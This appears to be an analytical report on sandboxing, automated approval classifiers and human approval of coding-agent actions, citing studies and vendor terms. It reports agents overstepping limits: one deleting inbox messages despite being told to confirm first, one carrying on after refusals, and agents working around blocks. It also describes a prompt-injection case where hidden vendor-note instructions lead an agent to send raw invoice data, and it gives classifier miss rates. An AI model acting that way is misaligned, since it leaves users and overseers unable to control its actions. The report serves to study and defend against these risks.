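Docker is harder to use inside a sandbox. Its commands work by sending requests to a service on the host, and Arrange Act Assert's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026), a developer's blog post, treats access to that service as access to the host. The post describes running Docker commands outside Claude Code's sandbox, behind approval prompts. This became impractical when the agent needed containers for its own work, so the post recommends moving the whole agent into a Docker sandbox, which has a separate Docker service inside its virtual machine.

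In this case the stronger boundary was also more convenient, but it doesn't suit everyone. Prasakis notes that developers cannot test native Mac apps in a Linux virtual machine.

### Failed tasks and higher bills

Restrictions also make the agent less effective. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task under each set of rules. In the open condition, the agents had administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The strictest rules removed those rights, allowed writing in only a few folders, and limited connections to 205 listed developer sites and the agent vendor's own sites.

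Under the strictest rules, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade.

The agents rarely gave up, and typically kept trying or built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from source when they could not download it. Davidovich and colleagues ran one task 100 times under each condition. The success rate stayed at 84 percent, but the median cost nearly tripled.

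Removing administrator rights lowered success rates more than restricting the network and disk. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the average success rate was 72.5 percent in the open condition, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent under the full restrictions. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurred before the network and disk restrictions were added. A virtual machine could avoid much of this loss, because an agent can have administrator rights inside the guest without having them on the host.

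The study probably overstates the loss for a developer who adds a sandbox on a laptop, where agents don't normally run as administrators. Davidovich and colleagues also did not tell the agents about the restrictions. Attempts that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. Claude Code names the blocked site in the command's result, which may save some of that effort.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own sample solution still worked under the strictest rules. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A company could make a similar check by running its usual build and tests inside the sandbox before an agent uses it.

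### Speed

The slowdown from isolation depends mainly on what the software is doing. Pure calculation runs almost as fast in a virtual machine as on an ordinary computer. *Performance Exploration of Virtualization Systems* (2021) timed a graphics rendering test at 72 seconds on an ordinary computer and 73 or 74 seconds in two virtual machines. It also found that Docker ran disk tests at close to normal speed.

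Isolation slows programs more when they make frequent requests to the kernel, especially under gVisor, which handles most of those requests itself. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) found gVisor slower than Edera, a system that runs containers in virtual machines, on every type of kernel request tested. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found disk speeds close to normal on most platforms, but gVisor was among the exceptions.

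Starting a sandbox takes time too. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) measures this delay for Docker and for the paper's own process sandbox. It also lists approximate start times of 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a microVM system, but tests neither.

Some sandboxes copy the workspace first so that they can undo the agent's changes. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) measured the delay this adds for a 250-megabyte project. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest wait in these studies, which was for starting a container whose software was not yet on the machine.

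| Isolation | Workload | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | Printing one line of text | About 6 ms, of which the sandbox added 5 | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | Printing one line of text | About 44 times as long as Sandlock | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | 100,000 requests to a Redis database | About 76% of normal throughput | Wang and Zheng |
| Virtual machine (Edera) | Processor benchmark | 2.14% slower than Docker | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
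| Virtual machine (Edera) | Starting up | 1.1 s, against 0.38 s for Docker | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Copy of the workspace | Installing a Python package | 6.51 s, against 4.69 s without the copy | *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* |
| Container, software not yet downloaded | Starting and loading three data-science packages | 17.4 s, of which 15.0 s was downloading and unpacking the packages | Sivaraman and colleagues |

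These studies used different computers, and several tested their developers' own products, so the rows are not a ranking.

For most agent work, isolation adds too little processing overhead to notice. A new Docker container takes about a quarter of a second to start, so starting one for each of 200 commands would add less than a minute to a job. Keeping one container open for the whole job would add the quarter second only once. By comparison, a single call to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, according to Wang and Zheng.

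Downloads are more noticeable. Installing every package in advance is difficult because nobody knows which ones the agent will use. Sivaraman and colleagues found that in 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Their solution saves several snapshots of a running sandbox with common packages already in memory. Restoring a snapshot with one large package took less than half a second.

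### Crashes and blind spots

A virtual machine adds another component that can fail. In the first version of Cowork, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Updates to the virtual machine also tended to break the local MCP servers inside it.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies with security teams install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When these companies evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the monitoring software out, so the software can detect only a single opaque process.

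Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs after an agent has acted, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A log might show on Tuesday that an agent altered a contract on Monday, too late for anyone to stop it. Docker Sandboxes offers a partial view of an agent's activity by listing the sites its sandbox has contacted.

A company may therefore have to choose between monitoring an agent and confining it. Confinement seems more valuable for preventing accidents, because an agent can delete a folder before a security analyst can read the alert. But a company that has promised its customers or regulators to monitor every computer may not be free to choose confinement.

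### Automated approval as a cheaper substitute

With automated approval, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This requires little setup and no virtual machine, and the agent keeps access to the developer's usual tools. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

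In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. The reviewing model, called a classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

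A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and the classifier then reasons about them more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user.

Anthropic tested the original version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach. The classifier blocked about 0.4 percent of the harmless actions and missed about 17 percent of the overreaching ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

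Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 commands, of which 5 are overreaching, and Anthropic's rates apply to all of them. The classifier would block 995 × 0.004, or about 4, harmless commands. It would miss an average of 5 × 0.17, or 0.85, overreaching ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 percent.

The quick first check alone would miss only 0.33 of the five, but it would block about 85 harmless commands. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

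The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, about 9 of which were misses. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in a large experiment. On a set of artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after the improvements.

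An outside test was much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing with a miss rate as high as 81 percent, in which 36.8 percent of the actions never reached the classifier. Edits to project files explain much of this, because auto mode allows them by design. The requests were also chosen to be difficult, so the 81 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent.

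A sandbox restricts commands without regard to what the user intended. If a command slipped past the classifier, the sandbox would stop it from deleting the home folder but not from deleting a needed file in the workspace. The classifier at least had a chance of preventing the latter. The two work best together, and Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defense inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Yet a user who keeps Claude Code's defaults gets the classifier without a sandbox.

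### How exceptions weaken the boundary

Developers have a reason to loosen the sandbox each time a tool stops working. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, gives the example of software that needs a local database. The agent runs the tests inside the sandbox, where it cannot reach the database, so the tests fail. O'Shei expects developers to keep opening holes in the network rules "until isolation is gone".

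A developer might respond by allowing connections to her own laptop. Apache Magpie recommends this setting for test servers because the traffic never leaves the machine. But the agent could then reach other services on the laptop, perhaps including a database with real customer records.

A week later, the agent needs Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from instructions in a project file. She adds `docker *` to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against this because the agent can edit the project file and then run Docker Compose with her full access. The file could, for example, give a container access to her home folder. She may still see an approval prompt, unless she has already told Claude Code to always allow Docker commands.

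Both exceptions solved a real problem, and together they returned much of the access that the sandbox had removed.

O'Shei supports this argument with no data. The closest data concern approval prompts, which people also loosen when they get in the way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also warns that if a safeguard keeps refusing legitimate requests, users may disable it or grant broader permissions.

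A slightly looser sandbox that developers leave on may therefore protect them better than a strict one they turn off. A better fix for the failing tests is to put a database of made-up records inside the sandbox, which takes longer than changing a setting but keeps the boundary intact.

### What unattended work saves

A sandbox can save developers more time on prompts than it takes to set up. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and each takes 20 seconds, including the time to get back to what she was doing, she spends about 33 minutes a day on them. With 84 percent fewer prompts, she would spend about 5 minutes and save 28. If the sandbox took a full eight-hour day to set up, she would recover that time in about 17 working days. If she had only 10 prompts a day before using the sandbox, it would take more than eight months.

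The larger benefit of isolation is that a developer can leave the agent to work unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that frequent approval prompts prevent a developer from starting a large task and walking away. If an agent asks for permission five minutes after she goes home, the job waits until morning. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container in which Claude Code can work without approval for each action.

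Most direct measurements of this benefit concern automated approval. Anthropic reports that at business customers that had adopted auto mode, developers who used it produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Those developers may already have been more productive, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. A sandbox should save a similar amount of time when it contains what the agent needs, but not when a blocked download leaves the agent stuck overnight.

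### Who bears the costs

*Agentics*, an essay on the software blog 12 Grams of Carbon, argues that developers want agents that are autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but can have only two of the three. It estimates that building an isolated service for background agents takes a month.

A month of one engineer's time comes to about 20 minutes per developer at a company with 500 developers, and four working days per developer at a company with five. A large company may also have a platform team, which maintains tools for its other developers and can fix each compatibility problem once, then distribute the settings to everyone. The main additional drawback for a large company is the loss of monitoring, which matters most to companies with security teams and formal obligations.

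A lone developer has no such help but often has simpler needs. If her project requires only its own folder and a few websites, the sandbox built into her agent may be enough. Small firms probably have the hardest time. They may have shared databases, private code packages and signing keys, as a large company does, but when the sandbox holds up a developer's tests, she often has to fix it herself.

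Vendors can take on some of this work. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, so its users get a basic boundary without configuring one. Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers on most plans for the extra computing that auto mode uses. Developers who run Claude Code's sandbox still have to maintain its exceptions, though.

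## Can users judge what an agent asks to do?

Approval prompts need no virtual machine and break no tools, so they are the obvious fallback when a sandbox is too much trouble. They protect a user only if she can recognize a harmful request and is still paying attention when one appears.

### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Anthropic found in its usage data that users accepted about 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent and suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that users pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Anthropic's engineers write that it appeared within weeks.

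Even careful users can have a high approval rate, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. One user refuses every harmful request, along with 6 percent of the harmless ones because she wants the job done differently. Her approval rate is 93 percent. Another user also refuses 6 percent of the harmless requests but approves every harmful one, and his approval rate is 94 percent. Usage data would barely distinguish the two. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, since users may have become less attentive or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands.

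Anthropic's better argument is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to push back. But people can disagree with a plan in many more ways than with a command that runs the tests.

Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent with experience, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report on agent autonomy, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The report adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the growth in automatic approval may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

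Anthropic's engineers think experienced users have stopped checking each step and now intervene when the agent goes off track. That is a sensible way to supervise a long job, but a single destructive command can finish before the user can stop it. Safety also isn't the main reason users intervene. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason they gave for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65 percent). Only 34 percent said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

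### A planted command

To test whether people catch harmful requests from an agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Automated approval blocked 89 percent of the same commands and let through only six that a tester refused.

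Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making automated approval the default. The setup probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The drop from 17 to 5 percent may also partly reflect which testers were still answering prompts, since those who approve quickly get through more of them. But even if people were three times as careful on their own machines, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

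Results from an informal browser game suggest that attention is a large part of the problem. Players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, in which the average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

The game used different commands and people, so the gap between 14 percent and two thirds does not measure attention alone. About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, which would keep players alert. Still, people seem to be much better at spotting threats when they expect them.

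Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45 percent of the time. Only 20.8 percent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Older research on warnings

Researchers documented the same habits long before AI agents, and Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) review some of that work in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens shown during app installation. A year later, Akhawe and Felt found that how well browser warnings worked depended heavily on their design.

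Habituation is psychologists' term for the loss of response to a repeated signal. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues on how warnings that keep changing their appearance reduce habituation. Approval prompts, by contrast, usually look the same every time.

An agent's permission prompts are harder to judge than most of these older warnings. An Android permission screen named a resource, such as the camera or the contact list, while a coding agent's prompt often shows a line of code the agent has just written.

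### Commands that hide their effects

The threat players missed most often in the browser game was `npm run analyze`, a command that runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7 percent of the time, even though the agent's log showed the full script just above the prompt. They missed only 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete the whole disk.

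*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents harming users' files. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision (some cases count in both groups). One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

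Like the deletions that Docker collected, these reports give no failure rate, but they show that paying attention is not always enough. A user who carefully reads `python3 setup.py` doesn't know what it will do unless she opens the file, and an agent that can edit the project may have just changed it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares how agent products ask for permission. Most of the products' approval prompts show a raw command on one line, which the paper ranks among the least informative presentations. Some prompts preview what will change, but mostly for file edits, where the user can see the old text beside the new.

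### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included reading secrets, using the internet and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Many developers who check the agent's code carefully are less careful about its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers can reread code later, but an approval prompt interrupts their other work, and they have to predict an effect that may never appear in the code.

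The survey linked one habit, reading diffs (line-by-line listings of what changed), to more careful approval. Developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets.

Awareness of the dangers alone did not seem to make developers careful. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, the second group had only 46 people, and a survey cannot show whether developers heard about incidents before they began approving actions without close review, so the result does not show that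 such news makes them careless.

Approving a request without close review can be reasonable. A developer who has seen the same harmless command forty times has little reason to study it again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the answers as reported habits rather than errors.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

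| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They are more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

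These answers probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. One interviewee called careful reading exhausting. Another, with three hours left to deliver something, said he would not read anything and would just test the result.

The 82 percent figure makes sense when the sandbox would contain the damage. But a sandbox removes most routine prompts, so those that remain are often requests to leave it. A user who trusts the sandbox may therefore be less careful with requests whose damage it can't contain.

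Some products save a user's approvals and apply them to later requests. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals.

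### The effort of supervision

Supervising an agent can be demanding even for people who say it reduces their workload. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right.

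Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Wu and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge observed that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. She also noted that operators get less practice at catching failures when a system rarely fails, so people may become worse at supervising an agent as it becomes more reliable.

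People also don't reliably notice when their own supervision fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but when the code looked plausible and nothing failed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. The study tested review of finished code instead of approval prompts, but a user asked to approve a harmful command also sees no error message, because the command hasn't run yet.

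### Letting users write the rules

If people are bad at answering a hundred separate permission requests, they might do better by setting a few rules in advance. A user could decide once that the agent must never read her private messages, and software would then enforce that rule without asking her again.

Enforcement has to come from software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

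Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant that attempted 18 actions during a simulated day of travel and email. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a 6 a.m. ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

The participants worked under one of three designs:

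- In the per-action design (34 people), the participant approved or refused all 18 actions.
- In the automated-review design (44 people), a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. It referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the standing-rules design (35 people), the participant first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fit no category and ran automatically.

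Participants with standing rules blocked the least overreach, at 39.6 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for those with automated review and 59.6 percent for those who decided every action. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and deciding every action remained statistically significant.

The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. These rules turned 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those prompts. Another 15 attempts ran automatically under permissive rules, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

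In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" could not have known what the agent would ask to do, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, but it didn't protect them when the prompt arrived.

| Overreach action | Approved, per-action design | Approved, automated review | Approved, standing rules |
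|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
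| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The percentages are shares of the prompts that participants saw. People with standing rules approved every kind of overreach more often than the others, and Yan's data don't show why. Part of the gap could arise because anyone who had chosen "never" had no prompt left to refuse. But that cannot explain all of it, because 60 percent of the overreach went ahead under standing rules even after counting everything the rules blocked or allowed automatically, compared with 40 percent in the per-action design. Perhaps a prompt feels safer to people when their own rule triggered it.

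In the automated-review group, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. The weak point in this study was the human decision that followed the model's warning.

Rules cut the number of prompts from 18 per person to about 11, but the total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be chance. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

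I don't count every approval in the table as an error. Many travelers would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight without being asked. The approvals involving private messages and the deleted timesheet are harder to excuse. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about similar actions, and some said an assistant should never do them. Participants in the standing-rules group later saw prompts for 56 actions of the kind they had ruled out, and they approved 24.

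Yan's study also has some ordinary weaknesses. The scripted day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random but later recruited only for the standing-rules group, though the results for the original 94 participants were similar. The four categories may also have been too broad, since a rule about spending has to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. People might choose "never" more often if they could apply it only to purchases they had not requested, for example.

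### Showing the consequence

Better permission prompts might help users more than better rules. Hossain and colleagues begin with an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. This request looks fine on its own because the tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The user can see the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

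Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which used a different approval screen. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The last organized the same facts as that log around the outcome. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the steps that proved this. It did not tell participants whether the action broke the rules.

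| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, people approved forbidden requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests on each screen.

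Even with the best screen, users approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they took twice as long to decide as with the plainest one. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend about 55 minutes on decisions instead of 27. Few people would keep that up, and fatigue may cancel out the benefit of the extra detail.

The trade-off also depends on how rare forbidden requests are. In the experiment, half the requests were forbidden, and the best screen looked like a clear improvement. If only 1 request in 1,000 were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, that screen would lead people to refuse about 190 more legitimate requests for each additional forbidden one they stopped. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend testing it.

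Richer displays can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they checked an agent's work against a list of its steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests that a column of green checkmarks may have contributed, since some of them wrongly marked requirements as met.

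A screen doesn't help if the user sees no reason to look closely. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6 percent noticed the deception.

Some agents, such as Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, as Wang, Li and Tian mention. Users readily reject Claude's plans, which suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of their judgment. They know what they want done, and they can often tell from a plan whether the agent has understood it. But a user who approves a plan to "clean up the project" still doesn't know which folders the eventual command will delete.

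### From the laboratory to real work

Very little evidence comes from people approving real actions on their own systems. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated approval.

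That fits the experiments, but it is weak evidence about users' judgment. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and people chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also for flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than typical ones.

The surveys cannot fill this gap, because a developer who reports skimming prompts still cannot report the harmful ones she failed to notice. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, several people said they had recognized a lapse only after the output turned out to be wrong.

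The experiments do measure misses, but their conditions distort the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Participants had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But many of them also saw bad requests far more often than a normal user does, which should have kept them alert. Half of the requests were harmful in the approval-screen study, and 7 of 18 were overreach in Yan's.

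In experiments, most people refused most forbidden requests when they had the relevant facts and half a minute to decide. No study has found that they can keep this up through dozens of routine prompts, and the one large test found that they could not. Anthropic still says that automated approval is no replacement for careful human review of critical systems. That advice is sound for a reviewer who sees three requests a day, but she would be less careful after three hundred.

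Companies could measure this with their own employees. Many already send them fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With the employees' consent, a harness could occasionally show a harmless decoy request during ordinary work and record how many people refuse it in the first week and in the twentieth.

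## How do vendors, contracts and laws divide responsibility now?

If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its user usually bears the loss. The main vendors' contracts make users responsible for what their agents do, and cap what users can recover at a few months' subscription fees or a little more. Legislators have begun to change this, but the European law that goes furthest does not cover files used for work.

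### Duties by who runs the agent

In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI says that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". How much work that responsibility involves depends on who operates the harness and the computer it runs on.

A company that runs an agent on its own machines must manage the software, credentials and access limits, while the vendor runs the model and processes the data the company sends. If the vendor hosts the agent, it takes over most of the service's security, including isolating customers from one another. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what it may access and which actions need approval. The vendor must protect any customer credentials it stores, but the customer must limit the access those credentials give.

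Many companies combine the two. For example, an agent on a vendor's servers might reach a payroll database through a connector on the company's own network. The company stays responsible for that connector, even though the vendor's agent starts each request. OpenAI also cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate anything, so a company cannot assume that a vendor's harness includes a sandbox.

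Anthropic divides the work similarly for Claude Code. For cloud sessions on its own servers, it supplies a separate virtual machine, limits network access by default and logs what happens. An organization that routes these sessions to its own servers becomes responsible for isolation, network rules and Git credentials. A user could easily misjudge a third arrangement, Remote Control, because she works in a web interface, as in a cloud session, but the agent runs on her own computer without a cloud virtual machine or a sandbox.

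On a laptop, Anthropic enforces the approval rules of the user's current mode, but the user has to turn on the sandbox herself. Anthropic advises her to review commands before approving them, check changes to critical files, use a virtual machine for scripts that interact with outside web services, and either write her own MCP servers or use providers she trusts. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server, so a listing does not prove that a connector is safe.

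### What the contracts exclude

The documentation explains how to use a product safely, but the terms of service determine what a customer can claim if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", which are things the service does on their behalf, such as operating software. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on Actions without checking them. Checking does little good with a deletion, because it is complete before the user can look at the result.

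OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions of the company's personal agents, called dots, and "related agentic features". Users decide what access and instructions to give them, and must provide oversight that suits the possible consequences, including "appropriate limits". The terms don't mention sandboxes, but a user who had switched one off might struggle to show that their limits were appropriate.

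The section on Codex covers only licenses for the code Codex writes. A dispute over files that Codex deleted would probably depend on the agentic features section and OpenAI's general terms. Customers who install OpenAI's software on their own machines are in no better position, because the same disclaimers apply.

Both companies provide their services "as is", which means they don't guarantee that the services will work properly or suit a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) explicitly exclude any guarantee that content will not be lost or altered.

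The terms also limit how much the vendor would have to pay, and the limit depends on the plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to everyone on an individual plan, including people who use Claude Code or Claude Cowork for work. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business plans and the API, and its *Service Specific Terms* set a separate limit for beta products under those commercial terms.

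| Terms | Customers or products covered | Most the vendor would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Free, Pro and Max plans | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial | Team and Enterprise plans, API | The last 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, beta | Products in preview or trial form | $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
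| OpenAI, Terms of Use (January 2026) | Individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | $100 or the last 12 months' payments for the service, whichever is greater |

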